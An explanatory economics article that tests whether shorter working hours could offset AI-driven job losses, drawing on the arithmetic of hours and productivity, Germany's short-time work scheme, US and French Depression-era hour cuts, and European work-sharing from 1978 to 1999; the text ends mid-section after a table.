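# Can Work-Sharing Absorb Large-Scale AI Automation Without Mass Unemployment?

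## What work-sharing is and the arithmetic behind it

Work-sharing means cutting hours per worker to keep or create jobs. A firm with a fifth less work to do can dismiss a fifth of its staff, or it can keep everyone on a four-day week. Governments, unions and employers have tried versions of the second option since the early twentieth century, mostly in recessions, when they expected demand to return. A recession is a temporary shock, after which demand for labour recovers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder case because machines could take over a large share of paid work permanently, which would be a lasting, or structural, shock. Shorter hours might still spread the remaining work among everyone who wants some. Judging how far this could go requires evidence on how past schemes affected jobs, hours and wages, and some simple arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

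### Three forms

In short-time work, a firm temporarily cuts hours but keeps its staff, and public funds replace part of the lost pay. Germany set up its first such scheme, Kurzarbeit, in 1910, according to the European Commission's *Job retention schemes in perspective* (2025). A statutory cut lowers standard weekly hours, beyond which overtime pay is usually due, across all or most of a country. A bargained cut is one that unions and employers negotiate for a single industry or company.

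| Form | Who decides | Who pays for the missing hours | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-time work | The firm applies, often after agreeing it with staff representatives; a public agency approves | Public funds, the worker and usually the firm | Temporary, up to a maximum duration |
| Statutory cut in standard hours | The legislature | Workers if weekly pay falls, employers if it does not, sometimes the state through subsidies | Until another law changes it |
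| Bargained cut | Unions and employers | Whatever split the two sides agree | Temporary or permanent |

Short-time work supports hours that people don't work, whereas an ordinary wage subsidy supports hours they do, and a firm can receive the subsidy without cutting anyone's hours. Short-time work also rests on the expectation that the old job will come back. *Job retention schemes in perspective* explains that people on short time therefore do not count as jobseekers and need not look for other work.

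Laws on standard hours rarely forbid longer weeks. The American Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay most hourly workers time and a half beyond 40 hours, but lets employers decide whether to use those extra hours. Suppose seven people each work 40 hours and the law lowers the standard to 35. The employer can now get 35 fewer hours a week at the ordinary rate. Replacing them with overtime costs 52.5 hours' pay. Hiring an eighth worker costs 35 hours' pay, plus costs that don't depend on hours worked, such as recruitment, training, equipment and insurance. Hiring is cheaper only if those fixed costs are less than 17.5 hours' pay a week. The employer can also leave the hours unfilled and produce less.

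### What a short-time worker receives

The German scheme is the one most other countries have studied. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8b)* (2026), a leaflet for employees from Germany's federal employment agency, lists its conditions. The loss of work must be temporary and have an economic cause or follow from an unavoidable event, and the firm must have tried to avert it. At least a third of the staff must lose more than 10% of their gross pay in the month of the claim. If the firm has a works council, an elected body that represents its employees, the firm and the council must agree on the short time in writing. The normal maximum duration is 12 months. The labour ministry can extend it to 24 months when the whole labour market is in unusual difficulty, and such an extension applies until 31 December 2026.

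Take a woman without children who earns €3,000 a month before deductions and loses 40% of her hours. Her replacement rate, the share of lost pay that the benefit makes up, is 60%. (Parents get 67%.) The agency applies the rate to a difference between two net amounts, each computed with flat-rate deductions:

1. Full pay of €3,000, less 20% for social insurance, gives €2,400.
2. Pay for the hours she still works is €1,800, which after the same deduction gives €1,440.
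3. The difference is €960, and 60% of it is €576.

She takes home €1,440 plus €576, or €2,016, which is 84% of her usual net pay for 60% of her usual hours. In general, a worker who loses a share *c* of her hours, and whose lost pay is replaced at rate *r*, keeps 1 − *c*(1 − *r*) of her pay.

This calculation leaves out income tax. Including it would raise her share slightly above 84%, because someone who earns less pays tax at a lower average rate. The benefit is tax-free, but it counts when the tax office sets the rate on the rest of her income, so she may owe more tax the following year. In practice, employers calculate the benefit by subtracting one figure in an official table from another. In an example from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, a parent whose monthly pay drops from €2,336 to €1,181 has table values of €1,254.24 and €632.48, so she or he receives €621.76.

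Her employer owes wages only for the hours she works, but it alone must also pay the health, care and pension contributions on €960, which is 80% of her missing gross pay. If those contributions total about 40% of pay and are normally split evenly between employer and worker, the 60% of hours she works would cost the firm €2,160 without the extra contributions, which add €384. Each hour of her work therefore costs the firm about 18% more than before, even with the subsidy. Charging the firm is partly meant to discourage misuse, because a firm that pays nothing has a strong incentive to claim for jobs it would have kept anyway. Economists call money spent on such jobs a windfall effect.

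### Hours, workers and productivity

All three forms rely on one identity:

total hours = workers × hours per worker

Suppose a firm's 100 employees each work 40 hours a week and produce one unit of output an hour. Together they work 4,000 hours and produce 4,000 units. If better software raises output per hour by 25%, the same 4,000 units take only 3,200 hours. The firm can get those hours from 80 people working 40 hours each or from 100 people working 32.

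A 25% gain in productivity has cut the hours by 20%, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. If output per hour grows by a fraction *g*, each unit takes 1/(1 + *g*) of the time it took before, so at constant output hours can fall by

1 − 1/(1 + *g*) = *g*/(1 + *g*)

A productivity gain of one third allows a cut in hours of one quarter. A gain of 50% allows a cut of one third, and a doubling allows a cut of one half, but no gain brings hours to zero.

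The effect compounds over time. According to the economist Dean Baker in *On the Money* (2026), American productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973. Ten years at that pace would cut a 40-hour week to just under 30 hours if output stayed the same. But output grew in those decades, and people took the gain mainly as higher pay and consumption, as they have since. Stella (2026), in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, calculates from US national accounts that an hour of work in American business now produces two and a half times what it did in 1973, so the output of a 40-hour week then takes 16 hours today. Yet hours worked in business per head of population were 10% higher in 2024 than in 1973. That figure also reflects how many people have paid jobs, so it does not measure the length of the working week, but it does show that productivity gains allow shorter hours without automatically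 producing them.

### Who pays for the shorter week

Suppose each of the 100 people in the example earns €1,000 a week, or €25 an hour. The firm then pays €100,000 for 4,000 units, a labour cost of €25 a unit.

After the 25% productivity gain, the firm moves everyone to 32 hours and leaves weekly pay at €1,000, an arrangement called full pay compensation. Hourly pay rises by 25% to €31.25. Workers also produce 25% more per hour, so the firm still pays €100,000 for 4,000 units, and labour cost per unit is still €25. By the inverse of the earlier rule, cutting hours by a share *c* at unchanged weekly pay raises hourly pay by *c*/(1 − *c*), so productivity must rise by at least that much to keep labour cost per unit from rising.

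If demand has instead fallen by 20% and productivity has not changed, the firm can sell only 3,200 units a week, which 100 people can make working 32 hours each. At unchanged weekly pay, the wage bill is still €100,000, or €31.25 per unit, 25% more than before. To keep the cost per unit level, weekly pay would have to fall from €1,000 to €800. Short-time work exists largely to replace that lost pay with public money.

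Cost neutrality alone may not persuade an employer to shorten the week, because the firm compares that option with dismissals as well as with its past costs. If it instead dismisses 20 people and keeps 80 at 40 hours, the wage bill is €80,000 and the labour cost per unit drops to €20. Workers keep the entire gain under full pay compensation, whereas with dismissals it goes to the owners, or to customers if competition forces prices down.

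The firm also has to pay for the software that raises productivity. If the software costs €10,000 a week, the firm's total weekly cost with full pay compensation rises from €100,000 to €110,000. To employ 100 people at 32 hours without raising its costs, the firm could pay them no more than €900 a week each. Workers and owners can divide only the gain that remains after the AI supplier is paid, so the rise in output per hour alone overstates what they can share.

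### Two calculations from 2026

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, applied the identity to AI in *AI, Unemployment and Work*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2026. He wrote that a 40% unemployment rate and a three-day week remove the same hours, to a first approximation, though the first sounds like a catastrophe and the second like a gift. Sixty per cent of people working full time supply as much labour as everyone working 60% of full time. The two outcomes differ in distribution, and policy has more control over that than over the technology. He suggested declaring an "AI dividend" and adding public holidays.

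This is correct for hours, but it doesn't show that workers would keep their incomes. For workers to earn as much in three days as they did in five, hourly pay must rise by two thirds. If 60% of the old hours produce all of the old output, output per hour also rises by two thirds, so there is enough money to cover the raise. But that money goes first to firms and their AI suppliers as revenue.

Tabarrok's historical evidence also needs a qualification. American working hours fell by about 40%, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a matching rise in unemployment. That is good evidence that an economy can absorb a reduction of this size, but this one took a century and a half, at an average of about a third of a per cent a year. Losing 40% of hours within ten years would mean a fall of 5% a year, roughly fifteen times as fast. Tabarrok does not expect such a rapid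 change. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says the transition could be bumpy but would be slower than the pessimists think.

Baker made a similar case with national totals in October. He doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom, but argues in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026) that if it did, shorter weeks and longer holidays could prevent mass job loss. The United States has about 150 million workers who average 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. Baker supposes that AI raises productivity by a third over a decade, and concludes that the same output would then take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker.

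Baker's conclusion does not follow from his premise. He cuts hours by a third, which would require a productivity gain of 50%. A gain of one third cuts hours by a quarter, to 202.5 billion, or 1,350 a year for each worker. If the country went to 1,200 hours per worker on a one-third gain, output would fall by about 11%. The error does not invalidate his argument, and the correct figure helps it in one way, because 1,350 hours is very near the 1,330 he gives for Germany, a rich country, today. Americans would work a 30-hour week with seven weeks off a year, compared with twelve weeks off under Baker's figure.

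The calculation still leaves out pay, which Baker addresses in *On the Money*. He lists stronger unions and a higher minimum wage before a shorter week in his remedies. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with about 6% now, and he thinks few workers today can bargain for raises in line with productivity. If he is right, many of them would earn less under a shorter week alone.

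### The lump-of-labour objection

Economists often object that work-sharing proposals rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the total amount of work is fixed whatever happens to costs, prices and demand. They argue that the amount of work depends on how it is shared out.

The objection refutes the simplest case for shorter hours. In the earlier example of 100 people working 40 hours each, suppose a law cuts the week to 32 hours and productivity doesn't change. If the total stays at 4,000 hours, the firm needs 125 people, so a 20% cut in hours creates 25% more jobs. But if weekly pay stays the same, an hour of labour costs 25% more, and employers will want fewer hours. How many fewer depends on the elasticity of labour demand, which is roughly the percentage fall in the hours employers want when the hourly cost rises by 1%.

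| Elasticity of labour demand | Hours employers want | Jobs at 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the fixed lump) | 4,000 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 3,578 | 112 |
| 1 | 3,200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,862 | 89 |

A shorter week adds jobs if the elasticity is below 1, though fewer than the identity implies, and reduces employment if it is above 1. The values in the table are illustrations, and the true elasticity varies with the industry, the country and how long employers have to adjust.

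The objection applies equally to the fear behind work-sharing, because machines cannot use up the work if the amount of it is not fixed. An essay at Econlib argues that the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 predicted a 15-hour week, was wrong because automation does not end scarcity, which is the reason people work. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, argues from comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it gives up least to do. In his example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot and Adam gives up only a quarter, so both gain if Adam grows carrots and trades them for her bananas. By the same logic, people would still have useful work even if machines were better at everything. This is a sound argument that human labour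 would keep some use, but it leaves open what that labour would earn, which could be too little to live on.

The objection also does not affect the identity, which holds whatever the total is. It has little force against short-time work in a slump, when a firm that lacks orders cannot sell more this month at any plausible wage, so the hours it needs are nearly fixed for a while. Nor does it prove that shorter hours fail, because the amount of work could rise or fall when the week gets shorter, and the objection does not establish which, or by how much. Baker and Tabarrok do not need to assume a fixed amount of work. They start from the pessimists' own scenario, in which AI has already reduced the hours that employers want.

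### Four assumptions

The calculations above give a simple answer because they rest on four assumptions. Most of the disagreement about work-sharing is about how far each assumption is from being true.

*The calculation assumes that output stays constant.* If productivity rises by 25% and sales rise by 10%, the firm needs 3,520 hours of work a week, or 35.2 hours from each of its 100 employees. If sales also rise by 25%, hours don't need to be cut. Some employers already use AI to produce more. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut an eight-hour task to two and that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work done. *Shorter Hours, Lower Output?* (Gomes, 2026) examines more than 250 legislated reductions in working hours over the past century and finds that actual hours fell while output did not. A decade later, national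 output was about 3% above the paper's estimate of what it would otherwise have been. That is good for living standards, but if existing workers make up the lost hours by producing more per hour, the reduction creates no jobs for new people.

*Hourly labour cost does not rise.* This is what the employer spends on an hour of work, including payroll taxes and the fixed costs of each worker. It rises if weekly pay falls too little for productivity to cover the difference, and pay depends on bargaining as much as on arithmetic. It also rises if the firm has to recruit, train and equip more people to cover the same hours.

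*Workers are interchangeable.* The identity treats all 4,000 hours as alike. Suppose the 100 people are 80 nurses and 20 translators, and AI takes over the translation. Cutting the nurses' week to 32 hours opens 20 nursing posts, but the translators cannot fill them without years of training. The more unevenly AI displaces people across occupations, the less a general cut in hours helps those who lost their work, and the more they depend on reallocation, the movement of workers from shrinking firms or occupations to growing ones.

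The arithmetic of work-sharing assumes that hours can be divided freely among workers, but many jobs include time that does not shrink with the week, such as meetings, handovers and keeping up with changes. If these take four hours, a 40-hour week contains 36 productive hours and a 32-hour week contains 28. Eighty people working 40 hours then supply 2,880 productive hours, while 100 people working 32 hours supply 2,800, so the firm would need three more people to keep up. On the other hand, a shorter week can raise output per hour, because the last hours of a long week are often the least productive. Packing-line work can probably be split with little loss, but a surgeon's caseload, or a lawsuit that one person has to understand in full, is much harder to divide.

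## Depression-era hour cuts in the United States and France, 1932 to 1939

Between June 1930 and June 1932, American factories cut their total working hours in half. Manufacturing employment fell from 7.56 million to 5.10 million and the average week from 44.5 hours to 32.8, according to *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, 2013). With millions idle while others still worked full weeks, dividing the remaining hours seemed fair. Walter Teagle, the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, compared it to rationing food. He said there was now "a partial famine in work", and that nobody would feed two thirds of the hungry and let the rest starve.

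Other people blamed machines for unemployment. In 1930 Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment", which arises when employers find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. In 1932 the Technocracy movement, led by engineers in New York, won a large audience for the idea that machinery had made the old working week obsolete. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the country's main union federation, also argued that hours had to fall because output per hour had risen. Employers who expected orders to return could shorten the week temporarily, but people who blamed machines had reason to want a permanent cut. The slump was mostly caused by a shortage of customers. US Steel was running at only 38% of capacity in December 1930, and labour-saving machinery would not explain why so much of its plant was idle.

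### Share-the-Work

President Herbert Hoover began asking industrialists to shorten the working week in November 1929, less than a month after the stock market crash. He relied on persuasion, and a presidential committee published pamphlets on how to arrange shorter shifts. The committee cited US Steel as a model because the company had as many employees in December 1930 as a year earlier, after cutting its average week from 46.2 hours to 34.4. In August 1932 Hoover put Teagle in charge of a Share-the-Work drive with the slogan "Job Security by Job Sharing". A Commerce Department survey in early 1933 suggested that 80% of employers had adopted some form of work-sharing, and that a quarter of people with jobs owed them to it.

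Hoover wanted employers to hold hourly wages steady, or to cut them no faster than the cost of living fell, so weekly pay fell along with hours. No public benefit replaced the lost pay. A steelworker whose hours fell in line with the company average lost about a quarter of his weekly pay. Unions wanted weekly pay left unchanged, but Neumann and colleagues note that nobody else supported this. The *Monthly Labor Review* article *Work-sharing approaches* (1984) describes "an emotional legacy of ambivalence" that still affected American views of short-time work half a century later.

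At least arithmetically, the shorter week kept people employed. Factories still needed 167 million hours of work a week in June 1932. At 44.5 hours each, 3.76 million people could have done that work, about 1.3 million fewer than actually had jobs. Hoover's work-sharing campaign cannot account for all 1.3 million jobs, since employers also shortened the week in earlier slumps without any campaign.

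To find out how unusual the 1930s were, Neumann and colleagues calculated what share of each three-month change in total manufacturing hours came from a change in the length of the average workweek. If total hours fall by 10% and the average workweek shortens by 5%, the share is about half. They then took the median share for each decade.

| Decade | Share of falls in total hours that came from a shorter week |
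|---|---|
| 1920s | 38% |
| 1930s | 51% |
| 1950s | 33% |
| 1960s | 43% |
| 1970s | 31% |
| 1980s | 27% |
| 1990s | 20% |
| 2000s | 15% |

By the 2000s, American manufacturers were making about 85% of their cuts through layoffs. Earlier economists attributed the difference between the 1930s and the post-war decades to the growth of unions, which often preferred layoffs of junior staff, and to unemployment insurance, which paid people who lost their jobs but not people on short weeks. These can explain only part of the difference, because the 1920s had weak unions and no unemployment insurance but still look more like the 1950s than like the 1930s. Neumann and colleagues attribute much of the rest to government policy. Their comparison is suggestive, but the depth of the Depression could also have changed how employers behaved, and medians by decade can't separate that effect from the effect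 of policy.

### The thirty-hour bill

After Franklin Roosevelt won the election of November 1932, the unions saw a chance to win shorter hours by law rather than by persuasion. The AFL's president, William Green, proposed a six-hour day and a five-day week. Three weeks later, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill to limit the work week to 30 hours, and the Senate passed it in April 1933.

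Many people in Roosevelt's administration thought 30 hours too extreme. The average factory week was already under 39 hours by then, so a 30-hour limit would have cut it by more than a fifth. Workers would have lost that share of their pay unless employers raised hourly rates by almost 29% in the middle of a depression. The administration drafted an alternative, the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed in June. Under this law each industry would negotiate a code that set minimum wages and limited hours, usually to around 35 a week. The codes could vary by type of job and size of city. They could also restrict prices, output and new factories, so many of them created cartels.

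### The President's Reemployment Agreement

Negotiating hundreds of industry codes would take months, so in July 1933 Roosevelt asked every employer to sign a temporary agreement with him directly. *The President's Reemployment Agreement* (Roosevelt, 1933) ran from 1 August to the end of the year, or until the employer's industry had its own code.

The agreement limited factory workers and artisans to eight hours a day and 35 hours a week, though employers could raise the weekly limit to 40 hours for any six weeks. The limit for office, shop and service staff was 40 hours a week. Shops had to stay open at least 52 hours a week unless they had already been opening for less. This stopped them from meeting the limit by closing early instead of hiring. The agreement exempted professionals, managers earning more than $35 a week, emergency repair crews and very small employers in small towns. Highly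 skilled workers on continuous processes could exceed the limit if production would otherwise fall, but they had to be paid time and a third for the extra hours.

The minimum wage for factory work was 40 cents an hour, or $14 for a 35-hour week. Employers could pay less where the 1929 rate for the same work had been lower, but never less than 30 cents. Office and shop staff were to get between $14 and $15 a week depending on the size of the city, with lower rates in small towns. Paragraph 7 barred employers from reducing the pay of anyone already above the minimum, "notwithstanding that the hours worked in such employment may be hereby reduced". With this full pay compensation, a worker whose week was cut from 42 hours to 35 cost his employer 20% more per hour.

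Signing was voluntary, but Roosevelt's administration pressed employers to sign by letting those who did display a Blue Eagle emblem and urging the public to shop only where they saw it. Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!* (2007) quotes the head of the programme as saying that 96% of commercial and industrial firms had signed up under the agreement or a code by November. Officials did little to punish cheating. They first took away an emblem in October 1933, from a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana. Compliance offices received 155,102 complaints over the life of the recovery law, of which only 564 reached the courts.

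Even so, the factory week, which had climbed back to 42.9 hours during the spring recovery, shortened to 33.8 by November. Employment kept rising, although total hours fell.

### Separating the hours from the wages

The agreement shortened the week and raised hourly pay at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two effects. In *Work-sharing During the Great Depression* (2011), the economist Jason Taylor tried to separate them by using industry data to relate changes in employment to the arrival of the agreement, with hourly earnings as a separate variable. Holding hourly earnings constant gives an estimate of the shorter week's own effect on employment, and the link between earnings and employment shows how much of the employment gain the raises offset.

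Taylor found that shorter hours created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months, but that higher hourly wages cancelled close to half of them, leaving more than 1.25 million. Most of those disappeared once industry codes with cartel rules replaced the agreement.

Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions*, re-estimated the effects with monthly figures for 115 sectors from 1933 to 1935. They found that in the agreement's first months the workweek was about 8% shorter, employment was 11% higher and hourly earnings were 11% higher, while weekly earnings were almost unchanged. When they held hourly earnings constant, as Taylor had, the employment gain was about 15%. Their estimates therefore imply that the raises prevented about a quarter of the potential job gains, compared with close to half in Taylor's estimates. They also found that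 employment was still about 12% higher under the early codes and about 6% higher after compliance weakened in spring 1934, so the gains faded more slowly than in Taylor's account. They note that his results are more sensitive than theirs to the choice of control variables.

Neither split is very reliable. Employers set hours and pay together, and an industry with growing orders could raise both wages and hiring. The figures from Fishback and colleagues imply that, at a given hourly wage, the agreement raised *total* hours by about 13%, which a shorter week alone would be unlikely to do. Some of the hiring probably came from the Blue Eagle campaign's pressure on employers. Fishback and colleagues also adjust for national industrial production, so their estimates leave out any harm the programme did by reducing production across the country.

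The same economists used a different method on factory records from eight industries. They compared the jobs that disappeared in plants above the hours limit with those that appeared in plants just below it. In steel works, the share of plants within two hours of the limit more than doubled between July and September. According to the American Economic Association's *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024), the comparison showed that employment rose by about 24% in August alone, a gain that lasted through October and then declined. The 24% is an upper limit, because plants with shorter weeks may have lost workers to the plants that were hiring. Hourly earnings rose 9.4% faster in industries that had started with long weeks, but weekly pay still fell there, despite the promise in Paragraph 7 that it wouldn't.

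### The 1938 Act

The Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act in May 1935. Congress regulated hours again in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which required employers to pay time and a half for hours above a weekly threshold but did not limit the hours themselves. The threshold started at 44 hours in October 1938, fell to 42 a year later and reached 40 in October 1940. The act also set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, which rose to 30 cents in 1939.

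An overtime premium works differently from a cap on hours because employers can offset it by lowering basic pay. Under the 40-hour standard, someone working 44 hours earns 46 hours' pay, since overtime is paid at time and a half. If the employer can set the basic rate about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been, the weekly wage bill and hours stay the same, and no one new is hired. The minimum wage prevents this only for the lowest paid. For everyone else, the effect on hiring depends on how freely basic pay can adjust and on the fixed costs of employing an extra worker.

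The Act did little to spread work during the Depression. The average factory week was under 37 hours when it took effect, so Neumann and colleagues think the overtime threshold hardly mattered before the end of 1940. By then the 40-hour week was already normal in many industries. Vickers told the American Economic Association that plants with 50- to 60-hour weeks had been common before the 1933 agreement and had vanished within a month. The Act wrote that norm into law, and the recently proposed Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act would amend the same law.

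### France's forty-hour law

France went much further in 1936. The Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties under Léon Blum, won the election in May, and 1.8 million workers were on strike by June. The Matignon agreements between employers and unions raised private-sector wages by 7% to 15%. Parliament then gave workers two weeks of paid holiday and cut the working week from 48 hours to 40 with no loss of weekly pay.

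Blum's government expected firms to hire people to make up the missing hours. It also hoped better-paid workers would buy more and larger production runs would bring prices down. But keeping weekly pay constant raised hourly pay by 20%, on top of the Matignon increases. For a firm that had not given paid holidays before, the shorter week, the Matignon increases and the holidays together raised the cost of an hour's work by 34% to 44%. Firms raised their prices. By May 1937 hourly wages had risen 21% in a year relative to consumer prices, but only 4% relative to wholesale prices, which are closer to what manufacturers received.

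France also left the gold standard in September 1936, and the cheaper franc boosted industrial production, which rose 12% over the next nine months. Production then fell back to its starting level just as the last industries were moving to a 40-hour week.

Economists can test whether this was a coincidence because the law took effect at different times in different industries. The government applied it by separate decrees, moving coal mines and steel works to 40 hours in November 1936, construction in December, textiles in January 1937, chemicals in March, paper in April and salt extraction in August. Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland (2016), in *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression*, compared monthly production in 22 industries as the law reached each one. The comparison is fair if the dates were unrelated to how each industry was doing, and they give good reasons to think so. Officials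 opened talks for 20 of the 22 industries in June or August 1936, and much of the delay after that came from technical matters such as workplace surveys, rest breaks in mines and the definition of "effective working time".

They found that production fell by about 5% when the law took effect in an industry. Over the following year, the total loss was 5% to 15%, depending on the specification. Production showed no unusual movement in the months before the law took effect, as one would expect if the law caused the fall. They also found that prices were 5% to 6% higher, but this estimate is based on only 12 price series, and it shrinks to about 2% and loses statistical significance when they drop the controls for each month.

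The study measures output and does not directly estimate jobs. The 5% fall in production is much smaller than the cut in hours, which was a sixth on paper and about 12% in the reported figures. Either firms hired more people or each hour produced more, so the law may well have spread work while making France poorer.

### The exchange rate and the pay rises

One view is that France recovered poorly because it devalued too late, not because it cut hours. Britain had left gold in 1931 and the United States in 1933, so by 1936 a cheaper franc no longer gave French exporters much of an advantage, and an American recession began the following year. Cohen-Setton and colleagues answer that the Netherlands also devalued in 1936 and recovered well. Their comparison between industries is a stronger reply because it removes the effect of any shock that hit all of French industry in the same month. This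 includes most of the damage from the late devaluation, and from the strikes and capital flight that other historians have blamed.

An essay at Econlib credits the dollar's devaluation with a 57% rise in US industrial production in the four months to July 1933, and blames the recovery law's pay increases for ending it. Production did not return to its July level until two years later, after the Supreme Court had struck the law down. Neumann, Taylor and Taylor, in *The Behavior of the Labor Market*, also say high wages and cartels probably slowed the recovery. The timing fits, though such rapid growth would probably have slowed anyway. An opposing theory holds that higher wages and prices help a depressed economy because people who expect inflation spend sooner. Cohen-Setton and colleagues tested a standard model of this kind on France, and it predicted that the forty-hour law would more than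 double output.

In the French case, it is harder to rule out that higher pay, rather than shorter hours, lowered production. The Matignon raises came in June 1936, months before the first industry changed its hours, so the study can largely exclude their effect. But in every industry the shorter week and a 20% rise in hourly pay took effect on the same day, so comparing dates cannot show which of them lowered production. Contemporary reports suggest that the shorter hours did some harm on their own. A French review wrote in October 1936 that metal producers were already short of qualified workers and that the new law would worsen the shortage. Employers could not replace the eight hours lost from a skilled worker's week by hiring unemployed people without the same skills, at any wage.

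Roosevelt's agreement and Blum's law both cut hours while raising hourly pay, without a rise in productivity to cover the cost. American hourly earnings rose by about 11%, and employers still hired for a few months, under heavy public pressure and with millions of people looking for work. The French increase was about three times as large, and production fell. Hoover's drive had avoided higher labour costs by letting weekly pay drop, so workers on short weeks paid for their colleagues' jobs through lost wages. A 40-hour week at 48 hours' pay would have left French labour costs unchanged only if workers had produced 20% more per hour from the day the law reached their industry.

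## Shorter weeks against European unemployment, 1978 to 1999

Unions and left-wing parties in Western Europe took up work-sharing again after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Unemployment began to rise around 1975 and did not fall back when the recessions ended. Employers in the 1930s had shortened weeks to get through a slump, but European unions wanted permanently shorter weeks because the shortage of work looked lasting. Their experience is therefore more relevant to structural change than anything Hoover or Roosevelt tried.

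### West Germany, the Netherlands and France

By the mid-1970s most West German industries had a 40-hour week and six weeks of holiday. Hunt (1998), in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*, describes what followed. In 1978 IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, began to campaign for a shorter week, and in 1984 it won one after a long strike. The metal and printing industries moved to 38.5 hours in 1985. Later contracts scheduled further cuts years in advance, and the metal industry reached 35 hours in 1995. Only a third of German workers belonged to a union, but union contracts covered about 90% of them, so shorter weeks spread to other industries.

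Unions and employers still bargained over pay every year, and the unions usually claimed to have won full pay compensation. In return for shorter hours, employers could vary a plant's weekly hours without paying overtime, as long as they averaged out to the standard over some months, though surveys found that few firms did this.

On 24 November 1982, without a strike, Dutch unions and employers signed a two-page text, now known as the Wassenaar agreement, in the Labour Foundation, their joint body. Stichting van de Arbeid's *Centrale aanbevelingen inzake aspecten van een werkgelegenheidsbeleid* (1982) starts from the premise that even an economic recovery would not provide work for the whole labour force in the medium term. It recommends spreading the existing work through shorter hours, part-time jobs and measures against youth unemployment, provided this does not raise firms' costs. Negotiators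 could fund these measures by redirecting pay rises already in their contracts. The text does not specify a number of hours. Many firms chose a 38-hour week, and most of these kept the eight-hour day and gave everyone either one extra day or two afternoons off each month.

France shortened the working week by law. François Mitterrand, a socialist, won the presidency in May 1981, and his government aimed for a 35-hour week within five years. Talks between unions and employers made little progress. The prime minister wanted to let the talks continue into the second half of 1982, but Mitterrand overruled him, and the legal week fell from 40 hours to 39 on 1 February 1982. The government also added a fifth week of paid holiday and lowered the retirement age from 65 to 60. Unemployment kept rising, and within a year both supporters and opponents judged the law a failure. No French government tried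 to legislate the remaining cut to 35 hours until 1998.

### Why an hour's work gets dearer

A shorter week can raise hourly labour cost even if hourly pay stays the same, because the employer spreads fixed costs over fewer hours. For example, an employer who pays a worker €20 an hour, plus €100 a week in fixed costs, spends €900 on a 40-hour week, or €22.50 an hour. A 39-hour week costs €880, or €22.56 an hour, an increase of only 0.3%.

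Fixed costs matter more when the employer decides how to replace the missing hour. Overtime at a 25% premium, the usual rate in German contracts, costs €25 an hour, so hiring is cheaper at €22.56. Overtime becomes cheaper once fixed costs exceed €195 a week, or nearly ten hours' pay. With the 50% premium that American law requires, the threshold would be €390. European employers who spent heavily on training therefore had more reason than American ones to respond to a shorter standard week with overtime.

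The result is worse at a firm that already uses overtime. Suppose everyone there works 42 hours a week. Cutting the standard week from 40 hours to 39 raises the weekly cost of each worker from €950 to €955, because the firm pays the overtime premium on three hours instead of two. Hiring is now more expensive, but another hour of overtime still costs €25. Hunt points out that this gives the firm a reason to hire fewer people and work them longer, the opposite of what the law intends.

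Employers respond to dearer labour by selling less, at higher prices, and by using more machinery. A standard formula for an industry combines the two:

elasticity of labour demand = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

Here *s* is labour's share of costs, *d* is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%, and *m* measures how easily machines replace labour. Suppose labour makes up 60% of costs and *m* is 0.5. If *d* is also 0.5, the elasticity of labour demand is 0.5. *Reduction of Working Time* (Börsch-Supan, 2002) cites British estimates of *d* close to 0.5 for broad groups of consumer goods such as food and clothing. An exporter whose customers can easily buy from a foreign rival might face a *d* of 2, which raises the elasticity of labour demand to 1.4. German metal firms may have been in this position, since their employers' federation argued that shorter weeks made them less competitive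 abroad.

### The demand for pay compensation

In practice unions did ask for raises. Calmfors (1985), in *Work sharing, employment and wages*, modelled a union that sets the wage while employers decide how many people to hire. He found that the effects of a shorter week on wages and jobs could generally be positive or negative. When an hour from one worker is a perfect substitute for an hour from another, the effect on the wage depends on how long members already work. If they work no more than the union considers best for them, the union responds to a shorter week by raising the wage. If they work longer, the wage can rise or fall, because the extra free time has some value to them.

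German survey answers suggest that many workers were close to the first situation. In 1989 only about 10% wanted to work less for less pay, and 13.5% wanted to work more for more pay. Hunt mentions another pressure on wages in models of this kind. When weekly pay falls, a job is worth less compared with being unemployed, so the union loses less if some members lose their jobs because of its wage demand.

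Hourly pay could also rise without a union. Hoel and Vale (1986), in *Effects on unemployment of reduced working time*, considered an economy in which firms set wages. Firms that have paid to train workers want to keep them, so if a shorter week cuts workers' weekly income, firms may have to raise hourly pay to stop them from leaving.

### A one-hour cut in numbers

The next table combines these pieces for 1,000 workers whose standard week falls from 40 hours to 39. The last column assumes everyone works 42 hours before and after the cut.

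| Elasticity of labour demand | Jobs, same hourly pay | Jobs, full pay compensation | Jobs, same hourly pay, staff stay on 42 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,026 | 1,026 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 1,013 | 997 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,000 | 995 |
| 1.5 | 1,021 | 987 | 992 |

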